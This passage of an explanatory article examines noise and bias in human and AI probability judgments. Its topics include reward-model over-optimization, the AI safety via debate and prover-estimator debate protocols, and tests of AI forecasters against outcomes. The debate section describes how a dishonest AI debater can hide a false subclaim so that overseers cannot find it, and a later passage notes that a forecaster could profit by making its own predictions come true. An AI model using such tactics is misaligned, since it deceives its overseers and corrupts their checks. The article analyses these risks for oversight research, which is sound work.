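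Let φ be the share of the variation in single verdicts that comes from Var(q). After K verdicts per answer, the share for the average verdict is

Kφ/(1 + (K − 1)φ).

If φ is 0.2, this share rises from 20% with one verdict to 56% with five. Yin and colleagues had a grader judge each answer five times and dropped criteria that were unlikely to reach 50%. They kept a criterion if there was too little evidence to decide.

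On a benchmark of medical conversations, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Dropping unreliable criteria raised the average score on five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The comparison models also learned from averages of repeated verdicts, so the gain came from removing criteria. Increasing the number of verdicts from five to seven made almost no difference.

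These graders gave true-or-false verdicts, so the study doesn't show how much of the extra detail in a 0-to-10 rating is noise. The same method should work for ratings, with the variation between repeated ratings in place of q(1 − q). It would also work for people, though asking them five times costs more and they may remember their earlier answers.

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. Yin and colleagues removed randomness from the grader by making it always choose its most probable next word. Its verdicts became more stable, but agreement with human experts was over 15% lower than when the grader reasoned at length.

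### Errors that raters share

Human raters can also be consistently wrong. Suppose people choose the more confident-sounding of two equally accurate answers 52.5% of the time. Nobody would notice this bias in their own choices. It corresponds to a score gap of 0.1, which a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can still learn as easily as a real difference in quality. Neither finer scales nor averaging would remove the bias, because the raters share it.

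When groups of raters differ, it may be unclear who is right. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, almost as large as the 0.044 difference between the five-point and two-point scales. If men and women perceive the same toxicity but use the labels differently, an ordinal model with separate boundaries for each group could correct for the difference. If they disagree about what is toxic, developers have to decide whose judgment to use.

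### Training on differences that people cannot confirm

A reward model scores every answer to many decimal places, even answers that people can't tell apart. Training can then greatly amplify a tiny difference between scores. In the version of GRPO that Ali and colleagues describe, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven answers have a reward of 0.80 and the eighth has 0.81. The eighth answer then gets a value of 2.6, the same as if the first seven rewards were 0 and the eighth were 1. If the difference of 0.01 is noise, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference.

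Choosing the answer with the highest score favors answers that the reward model has overrated. Suppose the true quality of 16 answers has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward model's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2. If both are normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 0.39 above the mean, but the true quality of that answer will be only 0.08 above the mean. The other four fifths of the apparent gain is error. Researchers call the general problem over-optimization, and the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps limit it.

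People would need about 2,500 comparisons to have an even chance of detecting a true gain of 0.08. Testing whether the gain is as large as the reward model's scores indicate would take far fewer. If the gain were 0.39, people would prefer the selected answers about 60% of the time, and around 100 comparisons would give an even chance of distinguishing that from 50%. With a few hundred comparisons, a result close to 50% would be good evidence that the reward model had overestimated the gain.

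The comparisons can cover many prompts, so developers can check whether training improved answers on average even when nobody can confirm the improvement in a particular answer. They need new human judgments for this, because the reward model would repeat its own errors. But if the new raters share a bias with the people whose ratings trained the reward model, they will also prefer answers that exploit that bias.

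## Probability judgments in AI debate

When two answers are large pieces of software or research plans, people may have no idea which is better. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on such tasks. One system defends an answer, another attacks it, and the human judge's verdict is the reward, so training favors whatever wins debates. They hoped true answers would win more often, because an opponent can expose a false one.

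The judge can check a single disputed point instead of the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the change's author traces through the function, and the critic disputes a single step. After a few exchanges they disagree only about which version of a software library the program uses, which a person can look up.

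### How errors build up in long arguments

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 independent steps. If each step is 99% likely to be right, there is an 82% chance that all 20 are right. If each is 95% likely, the chance is 36%. A judge who can't tell 95% from 99% can't say whether the conclusion is probably true or probably false. The same error would hardly matter on a single step, where it adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score.

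If the steps are not independent, the range is even wider. With twenty steps at 99% each, the conclusion's probability can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. With twenty steps at 95% each, it can be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

Random errors partly cancel across the steps of an argument. If an argument depends on 20 independent steps, and the right probability for each is 97%, the conclusion is 54% likely. A judge whose estimates scatter independently around 97% with a standard deviation of two points will usually get within about five points of 54%. But a judge who overestimates every step by two points will put the conclusion at 82%.

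A dishonest debater can take advantage of this. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. The debater splits a false claim into, say, ten subclaims, nine of them true, so that nobody can find the false one. For example, the debater might claim that a very large number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the subclaims is false. But no known method finds the factors of such numbers quickly, and each subclaim looks about 90% likely. If the debater keeps splitting the disputed subclaim into ten, for five splits in all, an opponent who challenges subclaims at random will reach the flaw in about one debate in 100,000.

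### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors designed a set of rules in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
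3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A computer draws true-or-false answers from these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would follow. This is the consistency check. If the new estimates imply a higher probability than the old one and the prover said "too low", the prover gains, on average, in proportion to the gap. If it said "too high", it loses the same amount.
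5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the new claim and with larger rewards.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the computer's draw.

If the estimator gives a claim 60% and its estimates for the subclaims imply 90%, a prover that said "too low" gains 0.3 times that round's stake on average. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Before the first round, the prover also gets a small reward, which is larger on average when the estimator agrees more with its answer.

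For the false claim with ten subclaims, the estimator can give each subclaim 90% and add that exactly one of them is false. These estimates imply that the original claim is false, so they are consistent with an initial estimate of 0%. If the prover picks a subclaim and says "too low", it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1, and wrong once in ten and lose 0.9. On average it gains nothing, so the estimator only needs to be calibrated about where the flaw might be.

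Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always find probabilities that leave a dishonest prover with almost no gain. But "comparable" here allows for a large factor that grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. 2³ᑫ is about a billion for ten subclaims and a billion billion for twenty, so each round can have only a few. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Constructing one directly would require knowing the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to produce it.

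### Stability and growing rewards

An honest argument can also have ten subclaims, all true and all necessary. The estimator can again judge that each is 90% likely and that exactly one is false. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but only ten points off on each subclaim, and the consistency check finds no inconsistency.

The original version of the theory required stability to errors of size ε, meaning that smaller errors in the subclaims could not overturn the main claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) multiplies the available reward by a ratio r in each round, and r must be at least 1/ε. An estimator may lie completely about the main claim while making errors of only about ε in the subclaims. When the lie comes out, the honest prover earns only about ε times the available reward, so that reward must be 1/ε times as large as before to make up for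 what the prover lost earlier.

With ε = 0.1, r is at least 10, so five increases multiply the reward by at least 100,000. With ε = 0.01, r is at least 100, so five increases multiply it by at least ten billion.

Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint. The original definition limited errors in the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the corrected one limits errors in the overall probability of each subclaim and does not restrict whether the errors occur together. An argument is now ρ-stable if, for every ε, answers that are each wrong with probability at most ε make the main claim wrong with probability at most ρε.

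Suppose five pieces of evidence support a claim, each is 90% likely to be sound, and the claim is true if at least three are sound. The claim is 99.1% likely if the errors are independent, but could be as little as 83% likely if they tend to occur together. The goal in the 2025 description was an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. No argument can guarantee this under the corrected definition, because all the errors might occur together. ρ is therefore always at least 1.

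Rewards now grow by a factor of ρ in each round. To see why, suppose the estimator is off by e on the current claim and by at most e′ on each subclaim. Its new estimates put the current claim within ρe′ of the truth, so an honest prover with a stake of s earns at least

s(e − ρe′)

on average. In the next round it picks the subclaim with the error of e′. If the stake is now ρs, it earns at least ρs(e′ − ρe″), where e″ is the largest error one level further down. The two terms in e′ cancel. The same thing happens in every later round until the human judge settles the last claim, and the prover's total comes to at least se. With ρ = 4, for instance, an estimator that is off by 40 points can pass the check by being off by ten points on each subclaim. The prover then earns nothing in this round, but 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 in the next.

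The value of ρ depends on how the subclaims support the claim. The paper works out the second row of this table, and the other two rows follow from the same definition.

| Structure of the argument | ρ | Growth in rewards over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all of which must hold | 10 | 100,000-fold |
| Many studies, two thirds of which agree, and the majority decides | 4 | 1,024-fold |
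| Five studies, all of which agree, and the majority decides | 1.67 | 13-fold |

If errors of ε in every subclaim can overturn the conclusion, ρ is at least 1/ε, so the earlier figures still give a rough guide. But ρ can't exceed the number of subclaims, so a ρ of 100 would require at least 100 subclaims in a round, more than the estimator could handle.

Large values of ρ also make training slow. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds, to get a useful training signal. For five rounds, that means about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. Splitting a long chain into shorter ones doesn't help, because a chain of 32 steps split into five levels with two subclaims each still gives 2⁵ = 32.

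Mathematicians know ρ as fractional block sensitivity, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) builds another debate protocol on the same quantity.

### What stability has to do with human judges

In the paper's mathematics, ε is an error in the estimator's probabilities. The human judge answers one simple yes-or-no question at the end and never has to state a probability. One could also interpret ε as the judge's resolution, so that someone who can't distinguish probabilities less than ten points apart can only judge arguments that survive errors of ten points. The paper offers only partial support for this interpretation, saying that stability is natural for "fuzzy human judgments" and that one should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise subclaims.

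The 2025 description is closer to the interpretation, because it has a judge decide whether the estimates are consistent. A person doing this by feel would miss small gaps. In the 2026 version a computer does the arithmetic, which seems sensible. The estimator's fine-grained probabilities can also come from an AI system, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to "true" and "false" as its next word.

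The theory therefore requires correct judgments rather than fine ones. The proof treats the person's answers as the truth in the last round, which has the largest stake. With ρ = 4 and five increases, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096 of that stake. If the judge misjudges 1% of the final claims, a prover that follows the strategy in the proof loses 1% of the stake on average, about 40 times the guaranteed payoff. It could avoid some of these losses by answering "about right" when it agrees with the estimator, but the theorem doesn't cover judges who make mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which uses a different model of learning through debate, also finds that an unreliable judge can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

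Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones. When a reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, Irving accepted that such a bias can make the result unsafe even if the debate itself works perfectly. UK AISI has sketched a partial remedy, in which ε instead means the share of questions that human judges get wrong. The critic may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions, so the other side can win only with an argument that survives those errors. It is hard to decide which questions to count, because judges might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions while trained debaters steer most debates into that 1%. There is also no obvious way to measure ε where nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little.

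### Arguments that need every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that they need stability for usefulness, not for safety. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the estimator can still defeat it, so the prover gains nothing on average by making a false claim. But some true claims also lose, including some that both systems can correctly identify as true. The guarantee assumes that the estimator's knowledge roughly matches the prover's, as it would if both were copies of one model. It applies to average rewards, not to the verdict in any particular debate.

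Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge at the bottom of the argument. Their construction goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. It takes a majority vote among several pieces of evidence after each logical step to correct errors before they build up. A chain of 20 independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, has a 12% chance of holding. If each step is instead decided by a majority vote among five independent pieces of evidence, each 90% reliable, the chance is 84%.

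That result relies on the original definition of stability, so it may not hold under the corrected one. It also requires independent evidence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if evidence is independent. Two studies may use the same data with no mention of this in either one.

Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that it should change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. She read the original condition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. This excluded "any argument structure where errors can accumulate", such as a proof in which every step has to be correct. She also said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she gave in 2020. The difficulty in those examples was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol doesn't do this because it rejects both.

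The corrected definition weakens her first point because it allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ, so a chain of ten steps is now admissible. But such a chain has the largest ρ that ten subclaims can have, which makes the protocol little more efficient than searching the whole argument, so in practice her objection mostly stands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Much of what developers want to check, such as whether a long plan is safe, may fall between these two kinds of claim.

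### How well calibrated debate judges are

No experiment has tried these rules with people, but several have recorded judges' probabilities in simpler debates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges assessed answers about a story they could not read, while the debaters quoted from it. After debates between people, the judges' final probabilities differed by an average of 11 percentage points from how often they were right. The judges tended to be underconfident below 90% and were overconfident between 90% and 100%. This overconfidence appeared in every setting, including consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser, and debates between AI systems.

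In an argument with many steps, overconfidence is most harmful when probabilities are near 100%, because mistaking 95% for 99% at each step can reverse the conclusion.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half held skeptical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after hearing from AI systems. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final Brier scores were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Overconfidence was again greatest at high ratings, here above 80%.

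A Brier score of 0.231 is not very good. The judges were right 70.1% of the time, and would have got a better score of about 0.21 by always saying "70%", so the variation in their ratings seems to have made their score worse. The answer format may be part of the problem. A rating of 30% makes sense as "not very confident", but not as the probability that the answer a judge has chosen out of two is correct, which should be at least 50%.

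Confidence was more informative in a larger study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among everyone who saw a debate on the claim they were judging, including those who later discussed it with others, 61.3% were right. Accuracy was 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75 and only slightly higher, at 75.0%, among those with at least 85, who made 27.6% of the judgments. High ratings therefore identified better judgments, but people who gave 85 or more were right at least ten percentage points less often than their ratings implied.

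Carro and colleagues also tried weighting votes by confidence, as UK AISI has suggested. After the debate, groups were right 65.3% of the time with weighted votes and 62.5% with equal ones. But weighted votes had the same lead before the debate (45.8% against 43.1%), so debate improved both by 19.4 points. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Debate may also make it less important to find the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped for. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the accuracy and calibration of 21 judges varied less in debate than in consultancy, mainly because judges differed a lot in how they handled a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer.

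### Scoring debaters by the judge's probability

If the judge's verdict is a probability, developers can reward a debater by how strongly the judge believes it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use this to measure how much a protocol rewards honesty. They have an AI system argue for the true answer and, separately, for the false one. The agent score difference is

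ln(p_true) − ln(p_false),

where each p is the judge's probability for the answer the system argued for, so each debater gets a log score. If the judge believes the honest system with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they can come from two different conversations.

The measure detects a failure that accuracy misses. If current AI systems are mostly truthful, a judge who believes whatever they say will be right most of the time. But that judge assigns a probability of 1 to a system's claim whether the system is honest or lying, so the difference is zero and the system gains nothing by being honest.

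Coarse answers can have the same effect. On NATO's scale, "likely" covers everything from 60% to 90%, so a judge who answers in those words might give the honest and the dishonest system the same verdict. Random noise is less of a problem. If a judge's numbers have a standard deviation of 20 points, about five debates of each kind give an even chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 60% with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting the difference between 62% and 55% takes about 45 of each kind. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate rewarded honesty more than the alternatives they tried, but their judge was a small language model answering school mathematics questions, so the result is weak evidence about people's probability judgments.

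### Testing small changes with people

Stability depends on both the argument and the people who judge it, and it may be impossible to prove for real debates. UK AISI has therefore asked for experiments on how small changes affect debates and similar methods when people take part. It knew of no earlier work on this question, and no direct test seems to have appeared since. The closest study is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), which changed how one side presented its case but kept the evidence the same. These changes moved the verdicts of 369 people towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

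Researchers could directly test how much a small change in probability affects verdicts by giving two groups of judges the same argument, with one subclaim's probability set at 90% for one group and 85% for the other. If that change moved the share of verdicts for one side by five points, the experiment would need about 540 judges per group to have an even chance of detecting it. If the argument were brittle, and the same change moved the share by 20 points, about 34 judges per group would be enough.

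Barnes would prefer fewer, better-trained judges who study each debate closely. She also wants success to mean that judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just that they beat a baseline. Accuracies of 58% and 70% fall far short of that standard, but those judges assessed whole disputes, while judges in prover-estimator debate would assess only the last and simplest claim.

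## Checking AI forecasts that are finer than human judgment

A forecast of 62% can't be reduced to a claim that a person can look up, as a debate sometimes can. Overseers also can't simply ask a better human forecaster, because the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

### How good AI forecasts are

Metaculus regularly holds tournaments between its best human forecasters, called Pros, and bots that developers build from language models. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in the latest tournament.

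| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last two results are ties only in the sense that the data can't show who is better. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval from about −6.5 to +6 points. Four individual Pros ranked above every bot, down from nine in the spring.

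If a point is a hundredth of a unit of log score, as in Metaculus's usual scoring, someone who says 65% when the right probability is 62% loses about 0.2 points per question on average. The gap between the two teams was barely larger. In the spring tournament, Metaculus's 95% interval for the gap was −4.87 to 2.37 after 99 questions. With that much variation between questions, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.26 would require about 38,000 questions.

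People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup. An AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, already considered people and AI systems tied after an AI came third in the spring. A season has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the number of AI systems near the top is more informative than who won. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five in the top ten that August.

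A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that could not be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. On the benchmark's index, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. The first two correspond to Brier scores of 0.0967 and 0.0973.

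Less than a year earlier, the gap between the best model and superforecasters was much wider. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives 0.081 for superforecasters.

The superforecasters' forecasts in the comparison date from 2024 and answer different questions from the ones AI systems get now. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they usually rely heavily on teamwork and updating. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. The index can also be misleading. *The copier line* reports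 that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months while their underlying adjusted score stayed the same, because the anchor for the scale had moved.

### Why reading a forecast is not enough

Suppose an AI system gives a 65% chance that a government will fall, and an overseer wonders whether 62% would be better. Reading the system's reasons may reveal a serious mistake, such as a missed news report or a misread question. But almost any argument for 65% supports 62% equally well, and Harford points out that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. The overseer's own estimate doesn't help either if it would vary by ten or twenty points from one occasion to the next.

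Outcomes can settle the matter, but only in large numbers. Take the questions on which the AI system says 65%, and suppose the events really happen 62% of the time. Let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the true one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, the number of independent questions has to be about

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

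The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₀ = 0.65 and p₁ = 0.62, the numerator is about 1.8 and the denominator is 0.0009, so n is about 2,000. The whole spring tournament had 297 scored questions, and only some of those would have called for a forecast near 65%.

If the AI system's forecasts are all three points too high, a single test can combine questions with different forecasts, and about 1,450 questions of any kind are enough. But combining them lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so a system that is three points too high on elections and three points too low on wars would look perfectly calibrated.

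Testing small probabilities takes a similar number of questions, but far fewer of the events happen, so the evidence is much weaker. With p₀ = 0.1% and p₁ = 0.3%, the formula gives about 2,900 questions. About three of the events will happen if the stated 0.1% is right, and about nine if the true figure is 0.3%. The formula is unreliable with so few events, and an exact calculation gives about 3,400 questions. The verdict then depends on whether at least eight events happen, so one or two wrongly recorded outcomes could reverse it.

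### Comparing two forecasters

Overseers often only need to know which of two forecasters to trust. Suppose one says a and the other says b about the same event, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between their Brier scores is

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y).

If b is right and the forecasts differ by g, this difference averages g² in favor of the second forecaster, with a standard deviation of 2g√(b(1 − b)). An 80% chance of detecting it therefore takes about

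n = 31b(1 − b)/g²

shared questions. With b = 62%, that is about 185 questions if the other forecaster is off by 20 points, but 8,200 if the other says 65%. The second figure is four times the earlier 2,000 because the test has changed. To show that 62% beats 65%, the outcomes have to fall clearly below 63.5%, the halfway point, and not just clearly below 65%.

Comparing two forecasters takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because a hard question then worsens both scores. If the right probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one forecaster always gave them while the other was always off by ten percentage points, it would take about 520 shared questions to tell the two apart. If they answered different questions, each would need about 6,100. The new superforecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect in the fall of 2026 should therefore be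 more useful than any further adjustment of the old ones.

Good Judgment gives an example in which the forecasters disagreed only slightly. Before the US central bank's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened. If the market said 92%, the superforecasters gained 0.0064 on the Brier score, which is real but very weak evidence that they knew more. (Good Judgment says that they have beaten the market on such decisions consistently, which would be much better evidence.)

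### What scores on resolved questions can miss

AI forecasters can score well by copying market prices. On ForecastBench, many questions come from prediction markets, and systems may be given the market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system that copies prices may be calibrated to very fine differences in probability without estimating any probabilities itself.

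*The copier line* therefore compares forecasters with the price instead of with superforecasters. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. This doesn't prove that none of them can improve on the price. If a system's forecasts typically differ from the price by two points, and the system gives the correct probability each time, the formula for shared questions gives about 13,000 questions for an 80% chance of showing that it beats the price. The standard for any single forecaster must be even stricter, because if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would seem to beat it at the 5% level by luck.

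Overseers can also withhold the market price from the system. If its forecasts stay accurate, it has information beyond that price. Such information matters most for questions that no market covers, where the system has no price to copy.

Waiting for thousands of outcomes takes years, so developers often use backtests, in which an AI system forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests provide as many questions as developers need, but the outcomes may appear in the system's training data or search results.

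### Rounding an AI system's forecasts

The rounding test that showed how much detail superforecasters' numbers contain also works for AI systems. One system can answer more questions in a day than a volunteer answers in a year, but the test can use only questions whose outcomes are known. By the same rough formula as for people, an ideal forecaster would need about 220,000 resolved questions for an even chance of showing that rounding to a hundred bins, roughly whole percentages, makes its forecasts less accurate.

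That number is plausible, since a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* analysed about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But no live tournament for AI systems comes close to that, so for now a test of single percentage points would have to use backtests, despite the risk of leaks.

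A positive result can show that a system's digits are useful without showing where they came from. If the system copies a market price of 63%, rounding its forecast to 60% will make it worse, because the market's digits carry information. As with people, the rounding test can also miss useful digits if the system is overconfident. Checking whether events forecast at 64% happen more often than events forecast at 61% avoids the overconfidence problem, but it still doesn't show where the digits came from.

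### Logical consistency

People can detect some errors in an AI system's forecasts without knowing the outcome or estimating the probability themselves. Suppose the system gives a 62% chance that a government will fall this year and, in a separate conversation, a 41% chance that it won't. The two forecasts should add up to 100%, but they add up to 103%, so at least one must be off by 1.5 points or more, even if we can't tell which.

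*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) builds a benchmark from such relations. In the table, F(P) is the probability that the system gives to P.

| Check | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 62% that the government falls, 41% that it survives |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 62% that it "falls", 57% that it "loses power" |
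| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if Q follows from P | 62% that it falls by June, 58% that it falls by December |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 50% and 40% for two events, 70% for either, 10% for both |

Other checks cover conditional probabilities. Fluri and colleagues also check monotonicity, which means that a series of answers can move in only one direction. For example, forecasts of the men's 100-metre record in 2030, 2035 and 2040 may fall but should never rise.

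The paraphrase check is also the most direct measure of the noise in an AI system's answers. If ten wordings of a question produce answers with a standard deviation of five points, a single answer of 62% could easily have been 57% or 67%. Developers have to use a separate conversation for each wording, since a system that sees its earlier answers can repeat them or adjust the new ones to match. They can average the ten answers to remove much of the noise.

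Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. A system that answers 50% to everything passes all four. A forecaster with the bias towards 50% that Costello and Watts found in people also passes them all. At the 25% error rate they estimated, this forecaster turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 30%, and the two still add up to 100%. The bias also keeps the probabilities in the same order and cancels out in the and/or check.

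A check on conditional probabilities catches both. The chance of P and Q together should equal the chance of P times the chance of Q given P. If the true chance of P is 90%, and the true chance of Q given P is also 90%, the joint probability is 81%. The biased forecaster reports 70% for each of the first two and 65.5% for the joint probability, which should be 49% to be consistent with the other two reports.

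Consistency checks cannot catch a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent but based on false beliefs. An AI system that mistakes last year's news for this year's could satisfy every law of probability and still be wrong about most things. Developers can also force consistency, for instance by replacing F(P) with the average of F(P) and 1 − F(not P), which guarantees that the negation check passes. This may improve the forecasts slightly by averaging out noise, but passing the check is then no longer evidence about the system.

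### Training on outcomes instead of human grades

Outcomes can also replace human grades in training. An AI system rewarded with the negative of its Brier score does best by reporting the right probability, even if nobody knows what that probability is. If an overseer instead grades forecasts by how reasonable they look, the system learns to produce numbers that look reasonable to someone whose judgments are noisy and biased.

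How the training algorithm uses the reward matters, though. Suppose the system tries two forecasts on each question, q + δ and q − δ, and the events have probability p. If an event happens, the higher forecast earns 4δ(1 − q) more than the lower one. If it doesn't, the higher one earns 4δq less. On average, its advantage is

4δ(p − q),

which is positive if q is too low and negative if q is too high, so training pushes q towards p.

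Now suppose developers use the common version of GRPO, which divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group of answers to the same question. With two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference was. The higher forecast's value is then

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which no longer depends on q. For events with a probability of 62%, it is always +0.24, so training pushes the forecasts up to 100%. Dividing by the standard deviation has undone the work of the proper scoring rule, and the system learns to exaggerate just as it would if the score used the unsquared gap. The remedy is to leave out the division.

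Even with the right reward, outcome training faces the same noise as outcome testing. If events have a 62% chance of happening, a forecast of 65% earns more reward than the correct forecast of 62% on the 62% of questions where the event happens. The system can learn that 62% is better only because the difference in reward is larger, and in the other direction, on the remaining 38%. Like a reward model, it can combine evidence from questions that share some feature, so it doesn't need 2,000 questions about whether a government will fall. But it will learn rare features slowly or not at all.

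Public results for 2025 and 2026 show rapid improvement in specialised forecasting systems but do not isolate the effect of outcome training. In July 2026, for example, three entries from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking, which uses only questions about data series such as stock prices. Torchcast told the Forecasting Research Institute that its system combines commercial language models with models it trained itself, gathers evidence, and generates several perspectives on each question. The top system in the main ranking, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. Developers would have to publish results for the same system with and without outcome training to show how much it contributes. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six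 months behind the specialised systems, which suggests that much of the gain comes from general improvements in language models.

Training on outcomes has the same weaknesses as scoring by outcomes. It rewards a system for copying prices if they are in the prompt, and it teaches only about questions that have resolved. In addition, a system that could affect events would score better by making its own forecasts come true, a problem that human grades don't have to the same degree. Harford illustrates this worry with a remark by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. Training on past events removes this incentive during training, but a system might still acquire the goal of being right.

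### Whether AI systems round too

Language models learn to write numbers from human text, and they often state their confidence in round figures such as 80%, 90% or 95%. The prompt can encourage this. Metaculus tells its own test bots to end with "Probability: ZZ%", where ZZ is a number from 0 to 100, a format that can encourage whole percentages and discourage forecasts between 0% and 1%.

Developers who can access a model's internal probabilities can get around the rounding by averaging the answers it might give, weighted by their probabilities. If the model would answer 60% with a probability of 0.7 and 70% with a probability of 0.3, the average is 63%. This works like averaging many rounded human answers, but developers only have to ask once. They again have to check forecasts against outcomes to find out whether 63% is more accurate than 60%.

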